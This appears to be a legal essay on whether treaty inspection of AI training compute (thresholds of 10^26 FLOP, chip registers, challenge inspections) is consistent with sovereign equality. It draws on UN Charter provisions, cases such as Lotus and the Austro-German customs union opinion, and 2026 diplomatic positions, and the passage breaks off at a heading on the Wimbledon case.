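# Sovereign equality and the inspection of AI compute: can states consent to verification by treaty?

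## What inspecting AI compute would involve, and why states object

Verification of AI compute means checking how much computing power a state holds and which AI models developers train with it. Proposals for an international treaty on advanced AI usually include some form of verification, because a government that restrains its own developers wants to know that its rivals are restraining theirs. Such a treaty would create a verification right, which is a right to obtain information or access in order to check whether a state keeps its obligations. That state would have a duty to provide the information or access.

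Governments and researchers describe the obstacle in different words, but they mostly describe the same worry, that outsiders would interfere in what a state regards as its own affairs. In legal terms, the objection is that inspection violates sovereign equality, the UN Charter principle that states are equal in law and none has legal authority over another.

### Why treaty proposals target compute

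A modern AI model is a very large set of numbers, called parameters. Developers set those numbers in a training run. Software feeds data through the model, measures how far the output is from its target, adjusts the parameters slightly to reduce the error, and repeats this an enormous number of times. One chip would take far too long, so developers spread the run over a cluster of thousands of specialised chips, usually in one data centre, that exchange intermediate results over very fast links. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations in the run, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP). It is easily confused with a chip's speed, which is measured in FLOP per second.

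Inspectors would count operations, even though the worry is about what models can do, mainly because operations leave physical traces. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI*, a brief by independent scientists that does not bind the UN, sets out the argument. Frontier models, the most capable general-purpose ones, need huge amounts of compute, and the clusters that supply it are bulky and easier to spot than data or code. Suppliers can withhold chips but not algorithms, which anyone can copy. Engineers can measure what a cluster is capable of. Production is also concentrated, with a single manufacturer, TSMC, making roughly 90% of the most advanced AI chips. Looking inside a finished model would be more direct, but the Board's scientists judge the current techniques too weak to prove much to an outsider.

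A compute threshold is an amount of training compute, or a size of chip cluster, above which treaty duties apply, so a university laboratory below it would have no such duties. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, use compute as a proxy for danger because the field understands AI safety too poorly to verify safety itself. They expect that states may later also have to examine what happens after the main training run. A threshold also becomes less effective as algorithms improve, because developers can get more capability from the same number of operations.

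Training compute has also been rising, doubling about every six months according to the Board's scientists. At that rate, a tenfold rise takes about 20 months. Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024), in *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, put the most powerful systems of 2024 at about 10^25 FLOP, so a threshold of 10^26 FLOP would have covered almost no developers that year but would cover the leading ones by the end of 2026.

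### Four states and one threshold

Suppose a treaty requires every training run above 10^26 FLOP to be declared and inspected. States A, B and C have joined it. A and B train frontier models, and C hosts a data centre that a company from A owns. State D is a non-party, a state that has not consented to the treaty.

To estimate the size of such a run, we assume in round numbers that each chip can perform 10^15 FLOP per second and that the run achieves 40% of this speed, because chips spend time waiting for data and for each other.

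- Effective speed per chip: 10^15 × 0.4 = 4 × 10^14 FLOP per second.
- Length of the run: 100 days × 86,400 seconds = 8.64 × 10^6 seconds.
- Work per chip: 4 × 10^14 × 8.64 × 10^6 ≈ 3.46 × 10^21 FLOP.
- Chips needed: 10^26 ÷ (3.46 × 10^21) ≈ 29,000.

A developer could use fewer chips by taking longer, and about 7,900 chips would reach the threshold in a year. At this speed and utilisation, reaching it takes about 69 million chip-hours regardless of the number of chips.

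The chips also do not have to be in the same building. Scher and Thiergart worry about sites of perhaps 5,000 chips that jointly train one model. Six such sites, if they lost no efficiency over the distance, would finish the run in about 96 days, and a treaty that covered only clusters of 29,000 chips would miss all of them. In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack, Trager and colleagues deliberately assume that such dispersed training will work with little loss of efficiency, and conclude that verification has to reach small data centres as well as large ones. A government that dislikes inspectors would therefore have to open many more sites to them.

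The inspectors would arrive in C, even though the data centre's owner is from A and the people in C may never use the model. C is therefore the inspected state, meaning the state on whose territory someone exercises a verification right. The Board's scientists point out that developers can avoid some checks by renting capacity in another jurisdiction. D is an obvious place to rent it because D has made no commitments.

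### The ways of checking

Wasil and colleagues sort ten verification methods by whose cooperation each one needs. National technical means require no one else's cooperation, because they are a state's own instruments for watching others from outside their territory, such as satellites. Imagery can show cooling equipment and deliveries of hardware, and infrared sensors can pick up the heat from the chips, so B could learn, without A's consent, that A has built something large. Wasil and colleagues extend the category to customs records, financial intelligence, electricity data and whistleblowers, some of which would require sources inside the country. But a hall of 29,000 busy chips may look much the same from orbit whether they are training a new model or running an old one for customers. A determined state could also hide the hall underground or inside a power plant.

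Declarations require slightly more of the inspected state. The Board's scientists describe a version in which a developer notifies its host government or an international body before training starts, and the chip supplier verifies the notification before granting access. If the declaration is honest, the other parties learn who is training, where, and on what scale.

Routine inspections test that honesty through scheduled or quota-based visits to sites that the inspected state has declared. Inspectors would count the chips and install cameras so that none could leave unnoticed. Scher and Thiergart think this could begin immediately. A count shows a site's capacity but gives little evidence of how the chips were used. Wasil and colleagues suspect that detecting a forbidden run would also require chips that keep activity logs. Visits to chip factories would show how many chips exist, and interviews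 and document checks at a developer's offices could show some of what they had been used for.

A party that suspects a breach can request a challenge inspection of any site, declared or not. Unlike routine visits, these inspections can check whether a state has a second cluster in a building it never declared. They are also the visits a state can prepare for least, and the building may belong to an intelligence agency.

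Chip registers come in two forms. One lists each advanced chip and its location, ideally from the factory onwards, and so reveals how much compute a state has. The other, which Scher and Thiergart call "compute accounting", records what the chips were doing. A data centre logs its workloads, and verifiers re-run some of them in a facility that both sides trust. The operator then has to show that the unexplained chip-hours are too few for a violation. The log would have to be fairly complete. A site with 100,000 chips has 876 million chip-hours in a year and the threshold run needs 69 million, so leaving 8% of the hours unexplained would be enough to hide such a run.

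Remote monitoring uses on-site instruments instead of human inspectors. The UN Scientific Advisory Board describes tamper-detecting power meters and bandwidth monitors that report how much energy the chips draw and how they communicate. These devices cannot reveal what the chips are computing, but they could help enforce a limit on the connections between chips. Scher and Thiergart describe groups of 128 chips with fast connections within each group and slow connections out of it. The slow connections have enough bandwidth to serve users but too little for the group to join a large training run efficiently.

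Hardware attestation builds the check into the chip, or into a secure processor beside it, which uses a secret key to certify facts such as the chip's location. The chip replies to servers around the world, and the delay in each reply limits how far it can be from that server. The verifier may learn only the chip's general area and nothing about the model, which appeals to states that fear spying. But anyone who extracts the key can fake the replies. Experts disagree widely about whether hardware checks could ever satisfy rival states. The Board's scientists report estimates ranging from two years and tens of millions of dollars to "total impossibility".

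Harack and colleagues judge that states could not verify rules on data-centre computation today, but probably could after about five years of serious effort. Scher and Thiergart say that physical access can often substitute for technology that does not exist yet. If both are right, a treaty that took effect next year would rely heavily on on-site inspections, which governments are likely to find the hardest method to accept, and less intrusive options would come later.

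### What the objection is about

Some states object because inspection could expose secrets. Even the location or capacity of a cluster can reveal something of strategic value, and Harack and colleagues call the tension between transparency and security the central political challenge for some AI agreements. Treaty drafters can provide for managed access, which lets the inspected state shield sensitive items while still showing whether it complies. Engineers can use confidential computing, a feature of recent chips that lets two parties run code both have reviewed on inputs each keeps private, although the Board's scientists doubt that it would hold against every state-level attacker.

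The other objections would remain even if governments were sure that inspectors would learn nothing sensitive, because a government could still deny that inspectors had any right to be there. The Board's scientists expect some actors to see verification as an overly intrusive form of governance of "their domestic matters", and Wasil and colleagues list both sovereignty and privacy among the concerns that on-site inspections raise.

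### What governments say, as of December 2026

The United States has been the bluntest. At a UN Security Council debate in September 2025, the White House science adviser Michael Kratsios rejected "centralized control and global governance" of AI, according to *What the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Reveals*, an analysis by the Washington think tank CSIS. In *Remarks by Director Michael Kratsios at the India AI Impact Summit* (2026), he said "We totally reject global governance of AI" and warned against international efforts that amount to "a sacrifice of national self-determination". In November 2026, during a visit to China, President Trump said he opposed "any form of globalist regulation", VOA reported.

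This is weak evidence of a legal objection to inspection. In New Delhi, Kratsios did not discuss inspecting data centres, and he defined "real AI sovereignty" as owning and using the best technology for the benefit of one's own people, which concerns capability and freedom to set policy. CSIS attributes the American position largely to strategy, saying the administration thinks international bodies slow innovation and are open to Chinese influence. The United States has not always held this position. Under President Biden, it backed the Bletchley Declaration of 2023 and the Council of Europe's AI treaty of 2024.

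China wants the United Nations to be the main forum for AI governance, a role the United States rejects for it. China's Global AI Governance Action Plan of July 2025 gives the UN that role, according to CSIS, and Vice Foreign Minister Ma Zhaoxu called at the Security Council for states to develop norms and standards by consensus. He also condemned "artificially imposed technological barriers", a clear reference to American export controls. These positions do not include an offer to admit inspectors. A consensus rule would let any state block inspection, and China might see a register that tracked chips from the factory as similar to the export controls Ma criticised.

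After Trump and Xi Jinping met in Washington in September 2026, the U.S. and China each published a short passage on AI, both quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (ChinaTechNews.com Staff, 2026). The White House announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" ("super intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI) and a communication channel for incidents. China's State Council announced a "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" and the same channel. Neither passage gives either government a right to inspect anything, or even a duty to declare a training run. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, found it unclear which incidents would count and what each side would have to tell the other.

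Later news added little of legal use. In November Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing models before release, according to the Russian state outlet Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026). Trump and Xi then met in Shenzhen on 19 November and agreed on "minimum guardrails" for AI, if BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) is right. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports that Bessent also described an understanding that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI, but VOA noted that no written statement after the talks included it.

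The United States and China were probably able to agree on an incident channel because each government chooses what to send through it. The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) quotes a White House fact sheet that describes the wider relationship as one of "respect, fairness, and reciprocity". A hotline is consistent with that description because each side can warn the other without entering its facilities. Going further looks hard for now. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, the former National Security Council official Chris McGuire suggested that the September results may be close to the most the relationship can support.

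Other governments have asked for more. On 21 September 2026 the leaders of Finland and Norway launched a declaration, *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026). Its signatories want UN member states to explore an institution "able to set standards, enable verification, and convene states when capability thresholds are crossed". Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, compared this institution to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN-linked body that inspects nuclear sites, according to *Norway, Finland propose international body to oversee AI development* (Anews, 2026).

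The phrase "enable verification" is the closest any of these initiatives comes to the treaty of states A to D, but it still falls some way short. The signatories refer to capability thresholds, which are harder to measure than compute, and do not say who would verify what. The declaration does not use the word "binding", although some press reports described it as a call for binding oversight. Twenty-two leaders signed at the launch. The leaders of the United States, China, Britain and France were not among them, according to Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026). By November, 32 states and the European Commission had signed, according to the UN envoy Amandeep Singh Gill in HeadTopics' *UN Secretary-General to Host AI Safety Summit in Barbados*.

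Singapore's foreign minister, Vivian Balakrishnan, told the General Assembly on 26 September that states should explore a treaty, "a UN Framework Convention on AI Safeguards". Garekar (2026), in *Singapore proposes a UN framework convention on AI safety*, explains that a framework convention, like the one on climate change, lays down principles and sets up institutions for later action. Balakrishnan cited both the IAEA and the International Telecommunication Union as models for setting common technical standards. A state could join such a convention years before being asked to accept an inspector.

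On 23 November, at a summit in Barbados, UN Secretary-General António Guterres urged states to agree by next year on a multilateral framework with independent, credible oversight, The Brussels Times reported. Its proposed elements include independent evaluation of frontier models, according to UA.News' *Guterres calls for global AI safety rules*. But Gill had said beforehand that the framework is neither a treaty nor a regulation, and Berliner Zeitung's *„Größter Machttransfer in der Geschichte der Menschheit“* found no evidence of commitments from Washington or Beijing. Guterres said he did not assume a one-size-fits-all model, according to WAM's *UN chief urges global AI safety framework as risks outpace safeguards* (2026). In a video message, Emmanuel Macron argued that access to markets should depend on accepting the principles of his Paris Call for AI Security, dpa-AFX's *UN Chief Urges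 Talks On Global AI Safety Framework* reported.

Mia Mottley, the prime minister of Barbados and host of the summit, said that small states often have no say in rules that affect them, and she wanted the power to switch off an AI system that her country had bought. She saw foreign companies that nobody checks as the threat to self-government. An appeal to sovereignty can therefore support inspection as well as oppose it, depending on whose data centre would be inspected.

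None of these initiatives gives anyone a right to inspect compute. States that wanted to write such a right into a treaty would have to answer two questions. The first is whether inspection subordinates one legal order to another, meaning that one could create, change or annul obligations in the other without its agreement. The second is whether a right to inspect can rest on the inspected state's consent even when inspectors ask to see a building that the state would rather keep closed.

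## What the legal equality of states means

Whether inspection subordinates one legal order to another depends on what kind of equality states have. States are unequal in population, wealth and chips, but international lawyers use "equality" in a narrower sense. They do not all mean the same thing by it, and inspection could threaten one kind of equality without affecting another.

### The texts

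Sovereign equality owes its place in modern law to the UN Charter, the treaty that founded the United Nations in 1945. Article 2(1) bases the organisation on "the sovereign equality of all its Members" but does not define the phrase. In Article 2(2), the members promise to carry out their Charter obligations in good faith, so the drafters cannot have thought that equality freed states from obligations.

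Article 2(7) looks more useful to a government that wants to keep inspectors out, but it restrains only the United Nations. It bars the UN from intervening in matters "essentially within the domestic jurisdiction of any state", which is close to the complaint about "their domestic matters" that the UN's scientific advisers expect to hear. It would not apply to an inspectorate that states set up under a separate treaty, and it leaves the Security Council free to take enforcement measures under Chapter VII, the part of the Charter on threats to peace.

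What counts as a domestic matter can also change. In 1923 the Permanent Court of International Justice advised on a dispute between Britain and France over nationality decrees in Tunis and Morocco. Nationality is normally a state's own business, but the judges held that whether a matter is purely domestic depends on the international obligations a state has taken on. If state C, which hosts the data centre in the earlier example, ratifies a treaty on training runs, a large training run in C is no longer a purely domestic matter, at least to the extent that the treaty covers it.

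In 1970 the United Nations General Assembly adopted the Friendly Relations Declaration, a long restatement of the Charter's main principles. It gives all states equal rights and duties regardless of their economic, social or political differences, and it breaks sovereign equality down into six elements:

- States are juridically equal, meaning equal as legal persons.
- Each state has the rights that come with full sovereignty.
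- Each state must respect the personality of the others, meaning their standing as legal persons.
- A state's territorial integrity and political independence are inviolable.
- Each state may choose its own political, social, economic and cultural systems.
- Each state must honour its international obligations in good faith and live in peace with the others.

The declaration is a resolution, not a treaty, but lawyers widely accept it as a guide to what the Charter means. An opponent of inspection could cite territorial integrity and the right to choose an economic system, while a defender could cite the last element. A state that agreed to admit inspectors and then refused them entry would be breaching a duty that is part of sovereign equality.

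According to *Sovereign Equality* (Koskenniemi and Kari, 2020), the General Assembly used the declaration to restate a principle already in the Charter because newly independent states, which had taken no part in drafting the Charter, wanted its provisions to serve their aims too. Western governments preferred to keep to legal equality. A British proposal of 1964 already contained most of the final list, though not a state's right to choose its own systems. Developing states tried and failed to add a right to dispose freely of their national wealth and natural resources. So the equality that the declaration protects is mainly legal. A state with no advanced chips has the same six entitlements and duties as a state with millions, and the list obliges no one to narrow the gap.

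### Equals have no authority over each other

The Latin maxim for this idea is *par in parem non habet imperium*, meaning that equals have no authority over each other, because only a superior can command or judge. The Swiss writer Emer de Vattel argued in an influential eighteenth-century treatise on the law of nations that nations are like free persons and are therefore naturally equal. Koskenniemi and Kari quote his conclusion that "a small republic is no less a sovereign state than the most powerful kingdom". The analogy with persons is not obviously sound, and scholars still look for better grounds. *A political theory of state equality* (Green, 2023) offers a new argument for the legal equality of states.

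The maxim comes up in court mostly in cases on state immunity, the rule that one state's courts may not try another state for its public acts. An early statement comes from the US Supreme Court in *The Schooner Exchange* (1812). Two Americans sued to recover their captured ship after it arrived in Philadelphia as a French warship. Chief Justice John Marshall held that the courts could not hear the claim. He reasoned that a state has complete power within its own territory and that any exception must come from its own consent. But a state that opens its ports to friendly warships implicitly consents to exempt those ships from its jurisdiction.

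Two centuries later, the International Court of Justice relied on the same idea to decide *Jurisdictional Immunities of the State* (*Germany v. Italy*, 2012). Italian courts had allowed victims of German forced labour and massacres in the Second World War to sue Germany for compensation. They had also let Greek claimants enforce a Greek judgment over the Distomo massacre, and those claimants had secured a legal charge on Villa Vigoni, a German state-owned cultural centre on Lake Como. Both governments accepted that immunity is a matter of law and not just courtesy, according to the American Society of International Law's summary, *Germany v. Italy*. They disagreed about whether it still applied to crimes this serious.

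The International Court of Justice held that it did. The judges derived immunity from sovereign equality. They classed what the German forces had done as acts of public authority rather than commercial dealings, over which many national courts do let people sue a foreign state. According to the International Crimes Database's *Jurisdictional Immunities of the State*, they also found the measure against Villa Vigoni unlawful. But they described immunity as procedural, meaning that it determines whether an Italian court may judge Germany, not whether Germany broke the law. Similarly, a state could be right that no foreign court may judge it and still breach a treaty.

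The case supports the objection to inspection less than it first appears to. The Italian judges were acting in Italy, against a state that did not want to be sued there, whereas inspectors from A would be acting on C's territory. C would therefore rely mainly on its sovereignty over that territory, which the Court treated as a separate principle and weighed against immunity. A company that owns a data centre is also not the state, so it could not claim C's immunity even in A's courts.

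A state can also waive its immunity. The Court named express consent as one ground on which a court may seize a foreign state's property. In immunity cases, then, the maxim applies unless the state concerned agrees otherwise.

### Four kinds of equality

People in this debate use "equality" to mean at least four different things, and these lead to different conclusions about the imaginary treaty with its threshold of 10^26 FLOP.

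- Equality before the law means that whoever applies a rule applies it in the same way to every state it covers. A tribunal would have to treat an undeclared cluster in powerful A exactly as it would treat one in C.
- Equal capacity for rights means that every state can acquire the same kinds of rights and duties. C can join the treaty and request an inspection of A, even if nobody in C has ever trained a model.
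- Equal rights and duties in fact would mean that all states actually hold the same ones. They would not under this treaty, since C has a large data centre to open and a member without one has nothing to show.
- An equal vote means the same say in making the rules, for example in a later decision to lower the threshold to 10^25 FLOP.

The United States, Britain, the Soviet Union and China used the phrase "sovereign equality" in their Moscow Declaration of 1943, which announced a new world organisation. The Austrian legal philosopher Hans Kelsen examined the phrase in *The Principle of Sovereign Equality of States as a Basis for International Organization* (1944), before it appeared in the UN Charter. He argued that equal states have the same capacity for rights and duties, but not necessarily the same rights and duties. Under the same conditions, they have the same ones.

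Kelsen thought this formula nearly empty, because a rule can discriminate through its conditions. A rule that grants privileges to any state that is a great power formally treats every state alike. So does a rule that sends inspectors to any state with more than 29,000 advanced chips in one place, although few states would ever meet that condition. Showing only that the inspection rule affects some states and not others therefore does not establish a breach of equality in Kelsen's sense.

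Kelsen found more substance in autonomy, another idea that lawyers connect with equality. On this view, nobody can bind a state without or against its will. It would follow that a treaty binds only its parties, that a majority of states cannot bind the minority, and that no state's courts have jurisdiction over another state. He thought all of this had exceptions. Customary law, the unwritten rules that grow from state practice, binds a new state that never agreed to it. States may also agree by treaty to obey majority decisions, so an equal state can accept in advance that others will sometimes outvote it.

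The UN Charter already departs from equal voting. Each member has one vote in the General Assembly, but any of the five permanent members of the Security Council can veto the Council's non-procedural decisions. It is more plausible that the sovereign equality in Article 2(1) never included an equal vote than that the drafters broke their own principle.

Simpson (2004), in *Great powers and outlaw states*, is less willing to accept that such privileges are compatible with equality. He examines how a legal order based on sovereign equality has accommodated great powers and regulated outlaw states since the early nineteenth century, and he divides equality into three parts. Formal equality is equality before the law, as when two states appear in court. Legislative equality means that states have an equal part in making the rules and are bound only by rules they have accepted. Existential equality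 is a state's right to exist and to choose its own form of government without outside interference. Great powers have repeatedly obtained legislative privileges, and states branded as outlaws have lost some of their existential equality. Formal equality has survived better than the other two.

With this division, an objector can specify which kind of equality is harmed. An ordinary visit to count chips does not affect C's formal equality. C's legislative equality would suffer if A and B set the threshold between themselves and told C to sign or lose access to chips. Its existential equality would suffer if inspectors used what they learned to pressure C over how it governs itself.

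Lawyers have long doubted that formal equality is worth much. During the French Revolution, the abbé Grégoire proposed a declaration that would have abolished ranks among the representatives of peoples. According to Koskenniemi and Kari, the German jurist Georg Friedrich von Martens answered that San Marino's representative would never be equal to the ambassador of France. Martens was right about diplomacy, but his point does not settle the legal question, because San Marino's weakness gives France no right to command it.

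### Anzilotti's test

*Customs Régime between Germany and Austria* (1931) gives the classic answer to how much a state can promise before another state acquires a right to command it. The Permanent Court of International Justice, the predecessor of today's International Court of Justice, issued this advisory opinion.

After the First World War, the victors feared that Germany would absorb Austria. Article 88 of the Treaty of Saint-Germain (1919) therefore barred Austria from giving up its independence without the consent of the Council of the League of Nations, and Austria promised to avoid any act that might compromise that independence. In a protocol signed at Geneva in 1922, when other states were helping to rebuild its finances, Austria also promised not to threaten its economic independence by granting any state a special regime or exclusive advantages.

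On 19 March 1931 Germany and Austria nevertheless agreed in Vienna to negotiate a customs union. They would adopt the same tariff, which each would apply through its own officials. They would remove most duties between them and share the revenue. Each would still sign its own trade treaties, but they would negotiate jointly as far as possible and neither would ratify without the other. A committee with equal representation would arbitrate disputes, and either state could leave after three years. Britain took the matter to the League Council, which asked the Court whether Austria could do this without the Council's consent.

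The judges advised by eight votes to seven that the union would breach the Geneva protocol. Their opinion had little practical effect because Germany and Austria had announced two days earlier that they were dropping the plan, as Anthony Eden told the British Parliament (Hansard, *HC Deb 16 September 1931 vol 256 cc812-3*, 1931).

The Permanent Court of International Justice read Austria's independence broadly, as the "sole right of decision in all matters economic, political, financial or other". The judges were interpreting Article 88 and expressly left aside any general definition of independence. This weakens the phrase as an argument against inspection, even though a state that has to admit inspectors loses some decisions about its own data centres. Even on their broad reading, the judges accepted that the customs union would not itself alienate Austria's independence, because Austria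 would keep its own government and administration and could leave; the plan failed because Austria had made a special promise in 1922.

The Italian judge Dionisio Anzilotti voted with the majority, which needed his vote, but disagreed with its reasoning in *Individual Opinion by M. Anzilotti*. He defined independence more narrowly, as having no authority above the state except international law. A dependent state, by his definition, is legally compelled to submit to the will of a superior state.

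Ordinary treaty obligations do not create that relation. They reduce a state's liberty, meaning the range of things it may lawfully do. Anzilotti accused his opponents of confusing this liberty with independence. He argued that a state remains independent "however extensive and burdensome those obligations may be", unless they place it under "the legal authority of another State". He cited the Treaty of Saint-Germain, which severely restricted Austria's army and economy but still proclaimed Austria independent. That would make no sense if severe restrictions ended independence.

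He then applied the test to the customs union. Germany and Austria would owe each other the same obligations, and he could not see how a treaty between equals could make one superior to the other if it created only reciprocal obligations. He conceded that the union would almost certainly restrict Austria's liberty more than Germany's in practice, but considered this irrelevant to whether Austria had given up its legal independence.

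It was highly relevant to a separate question of fact, which is why Anzilotti joined the majority. Article 88 also forbade acts that might endanger Austria's independence. Both countries already had a strong movement for political union, Germany's economy was far larger, and a nineteenth-century customs union had helped prepare the unification of Germany. The right to leave did not reassure Anzilotti, because he doubted that treaty clauses could hold back such social forces. He thought that a similar union between Austria and Czechoslovakia would probably have caused no difficulty, and that the danger would have been smaller if more states had joined the union with Germany.

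This second part of his opinion does not apply easily to compute. Austria, unlike most states, had promised not to endanger its independence. Under ordinary international law, as Anzilotti pointed out, a state may even renounce its independence. A government may have good political reasons to fear that inspection would make it dependent on a stronger rival, but it would need a special rule like Article 88 for that fear to be a legal objection.

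The same distinction separates sovereign equality from "AI sovereignty". Politicians who use the newer phrase, as Kratsios did in New Delhi, usually mean technological self-reliance, in which a country has its own chips, data centres and models, or at least controls the foreign ones it depends on. Dependence on another country's technology is what Anzilotti called de facto dependence, which he said was constantly increasing and had nothing to do with legal independence. A country that rents every chip it uses remains the legal equal of the country that makes them. A state could lose its equality by placing itself under another state's legal authority, even if it had its own chip industry. Inspection could reduce a state's self-reliance without affecting its equality, for instance if inspectors took trade secrets home to a competitor.

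### "No legal order is subordinated to another"

Objections to inspection often rest on the claim that no legal order is subordinated to another. A legal order is a system of rules that get their validity from a common source. For example, a building permit in C is valid because of a statute, and the statute is valid because of C's constitution. The claim is ambiguous because the other legal order could be A's national law or international law.

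Kelsen held that no state's law owes its validity to another state's, but that every national legal order is subordinate to international law. He traced the validity of a permit to a statute, the statute's to the constitution, and the constitution's to international law. International law recognises whichever government effectively controls a territory, and in his view this rule authorises each national order and sets the area in which it applies.

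Kelsen admitted that one could also start from one's own state and treat international law as valid only because that state recognises it. He thought the choice between the two starting points was political and that logic could not settle it. But a lawyer who treats one national legal order as supreme cannot recognise another of equal rank. On Kelsen's account, therefore, a government that insists on the equality of states has already accepted a law above them.

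The German jurist Heinrich Triepel had taken a different view in *Völkerrecht und Landesrecht* (1899), the founding work of legal dualism. In his account, national law comes from the will of one state and governs people within it, while international law comes from the common will of several states and governs relations between them. Because their sources and subjects differ, Triepel compared the two to circles that may touch but never overlap. Anzilotti was also a dualist, although as a judge in 1931 he too described international law as the one authority above the state.

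Suppose that C has ratified the treaty but its parliament has passed no law to carry it out, and a guard at C's data centre turns inspectors away. For a dualist, the guard has done nothing wrong, because only C's law binds him and it does not require him to let them in. C has still broken its promise to A and B. Kelsen would see the treaty and C's law as parts of a single system, in which the treaty ranks above C's statutes and could in principle impose duties on individuals directly. But he agreed that most treaties leave each state to decide who must do what.

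A government that says "no legal order is subordinated to another" therefore has good grounds to object to A's law applying in C, since Kelsen and the dualists agree that it does not. If the government means that a treaty cannot override its own statutes within its territory, it must rely on dualism. If it means that it owes the other parties nothing, neither school supports it, because even dualists hold that a state's treaty obligations bind it whatever its national law provides.

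### The argument against inspection

The argument that compute inspection breaches sovereign equality has two premises and a conclusion.

1. States are equal in law, and equals have no authority over each other.
2. A state that inspects a site on another state's territory exercises authority over that state.
3. So such an inspection breaches the legal equality of the two states.

The argument is most persuasive for a challenge inspection. B suspects that C is hiding a cluster and names a building. C's officials think the suspicion is absurd, but the treaty requires them to let the inspectors in within a day or two. C has to act on B's choice, which looks uncomfortably like Anzilotti's relation between a state that can legally impose its will and a state that has to submit.

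Anyone who follows Kelsen on autonomy would reject the first premise as too strong. Equals have no authority over each other unless they agree to it. The law of immunity supports this reading, since a state can consent to a trial in a foreign court and remain sovereign. Once the premise makes an exception for consent, the conclusion no longer follows for a state that has ratified the treaty.

However, consent alone does not establish that a state remains equal. If a state may renounce its independence, as Anzilotti held, then it can also agree to become subordinate, and agreeing does not make it less subordinate. A defender of inspection can point to C's ratification to show that the arrangement is lawful, but to show that C is still B's equal, the defender also has to examine what C agreed to.

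Anzilotti would accept the first premise and reject the second. B has a right against C, much as a creditor has a right against a debtor, and nobody thinks that a creditor governs the debtor. If C can inspect B on the same terms, the treaty makes neither state the other's superior. A one-sided right would be harder to defend because it would not be reciprocal, but it might still pass his general test. The Treaty of Saint-Germain imposed one-sided restrictions on Austria's army and provided for Allied commissions to supervise disarmament on Austrian soil. Anzilotti did not discuss those commissions, but he had no doubt that the treaty had left Austria independent.

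Triepel's dualism gives another way to deny the second premise. If the guard opens the gate because C's own statute requires it, only C is exercising authority in the building, and B's inspectors command nobody. This is convincing as long as C's officials unlock the doors and C's law requires the engineers to answer questions. It is much less convincing if the inspectors may break a lock or compel an engineer to speak. They would then be using enforcement jurisdiction, the power to carry out or compel obedience to law by physical or official acts, which a state may use abroad only with permission.

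Simpson's distinctions cast doubt on the conclusion, because "legal equality" may not mean the same thing in the conclusion as in the first premise. The maxim concerns authority between equals, but many of the complaints that make inspection feel unequal are about who wrote the rules, or whether a powerful state will use its access to interfere in politics. Those complaints may be justified, but the argument as stated does not establish them. The argument also covers only inspectors sent by another state. An international body is not C's equal in the maxim's sense, so an objection to its inspectors would need a different first premise.

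The disagreement over the second premise is about what happens when B names a building. If C already had a duty to open any building on request, B has only chosen where C must perform it. If C had no duty to open this building until B asked, B has created an obligation that C did not separately agree to, which is close to the definition of subordination. Both descriptions fit the same event, and choosing between them requires knowing exactly what C accepted when it ratified the treaty.

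## How a state consents to be inspected

International law forbids one state's officials from acting on another state's territory unless some rule permits it. This favours a government that wants to keep its data centres closed. But a government can bind itself by treaty to open them, and it then owes the other parties access even if it later changes its mind.

### Why inspectors need permission

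The usual authority is the *Lotus* case, which concerned criminal jurisdiction after a collision at sea. On 2 August 1926, the French mail steamer *Lotus* collided with a Turkish coal ship, the *Boz-Kourt*, on the high seas, and eight Turkish nationals died. After the *Lotus* reached Constantinople, Turkey arrested and convicted the French officer of the watch, Lieutenant Demons. France argued that Turkey could prosecute him only if international law specifically authorized it. Turkey replied that it could prosecute unless international law prohibited it.

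The Permanent Court of International Justice decided for Turkey in 1927, by the casting vote of the Court's president. It held that a state has wide freedom within its own territory to apply its laws to events abroad, but that it "may not exercise its power in any form" on another state's territory unless custom or a treaty permits it.

So B could ban imports of any model that A's developers had trained above 10^26 FLOP without safety tests, because B would enforce the ban at its own border. B could not send an official to count the chips in A without A's consent. Counting is a mild use of power, but an official inspection is still a public act, and the phrase "in any form" is broad. Satellites avoid the problem because they stay outside A's territory.

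The sentence about foreign territory was technically an aside, since Turkey had arrested and tried Demons on its own soil, but it is now more widely accepted than the rest of the judgment. Many lawyers now think that a state needs a recognised link to events abroad before it may apply its laws to them, but hardly anyone disputes that its officials need permission to act in another country.

The judges also said that restrictions on a state's independence "cannot therefore be presumed". If B claims a right to inspect A, B has to identify the rule that grants it, but A can refuse without relying on any special rule.

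### Whether AI clusters are armaments

A state must consent to the limit on training as well as to the inspectors. The strongest authority for this is *Nicaragua v. United States* (International Court of Justice, 1986), which arose after the United States mined Nicaragua's ports and armed the contra rebels in the 1980s. One American complaint was that Nicaragua had built up an excessive army. The Court declined to consider whether the army was too large, explaining that international law limits a state's armaments only through "such rules as may be accepted by the State concerned, by treaty or otherwise" (para. 269). It added that this applies to all states without exception.

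If AI clusters are armaments, state A may therefore own a million chips until it accepts a ceiling. But clusters do not fit the word "armaments" well, because the same cluster can train a weather model one month and a model that finds weaknesses in military software the next, and many of its customers may be civilians. A chemical plant is a closer comparison than a tank. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, inspectors visit civilian plants because of what they could produce, even though the convention does not class the plants as weapons.

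Whether clusters count as armaments makes little difference to whether A has to consent. If they don't, they fall under economic and technology policy, and the International Court of Justice said in the same judgment that domestic policy belongs to the state alone as long as it breaks no international obligation. The label would matter more under a text that uses the word "armaments", such as Article 26 of the UN Charter. That article makes the Security Council responsible for drawing up plans to regulate armaments, so a government that wanted such a plan for compute would have to argue that chips are armaments. Even then, the Council would have to submit the plan to the member states.

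A state can accept a limit without accepting inspectors. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 bans a whole class of weapons but has no inspection system. Similarly, A could promise to declare any training run above the threshold, and B would have no right to check unless the treaty also granted one.

### The *Wimbledon* reply

A government might object that it cannot sign away control of its own territory, because that control makes it sovereign. Germany made a similar argument in the first contentious case before the Permanent Court of International Justice.

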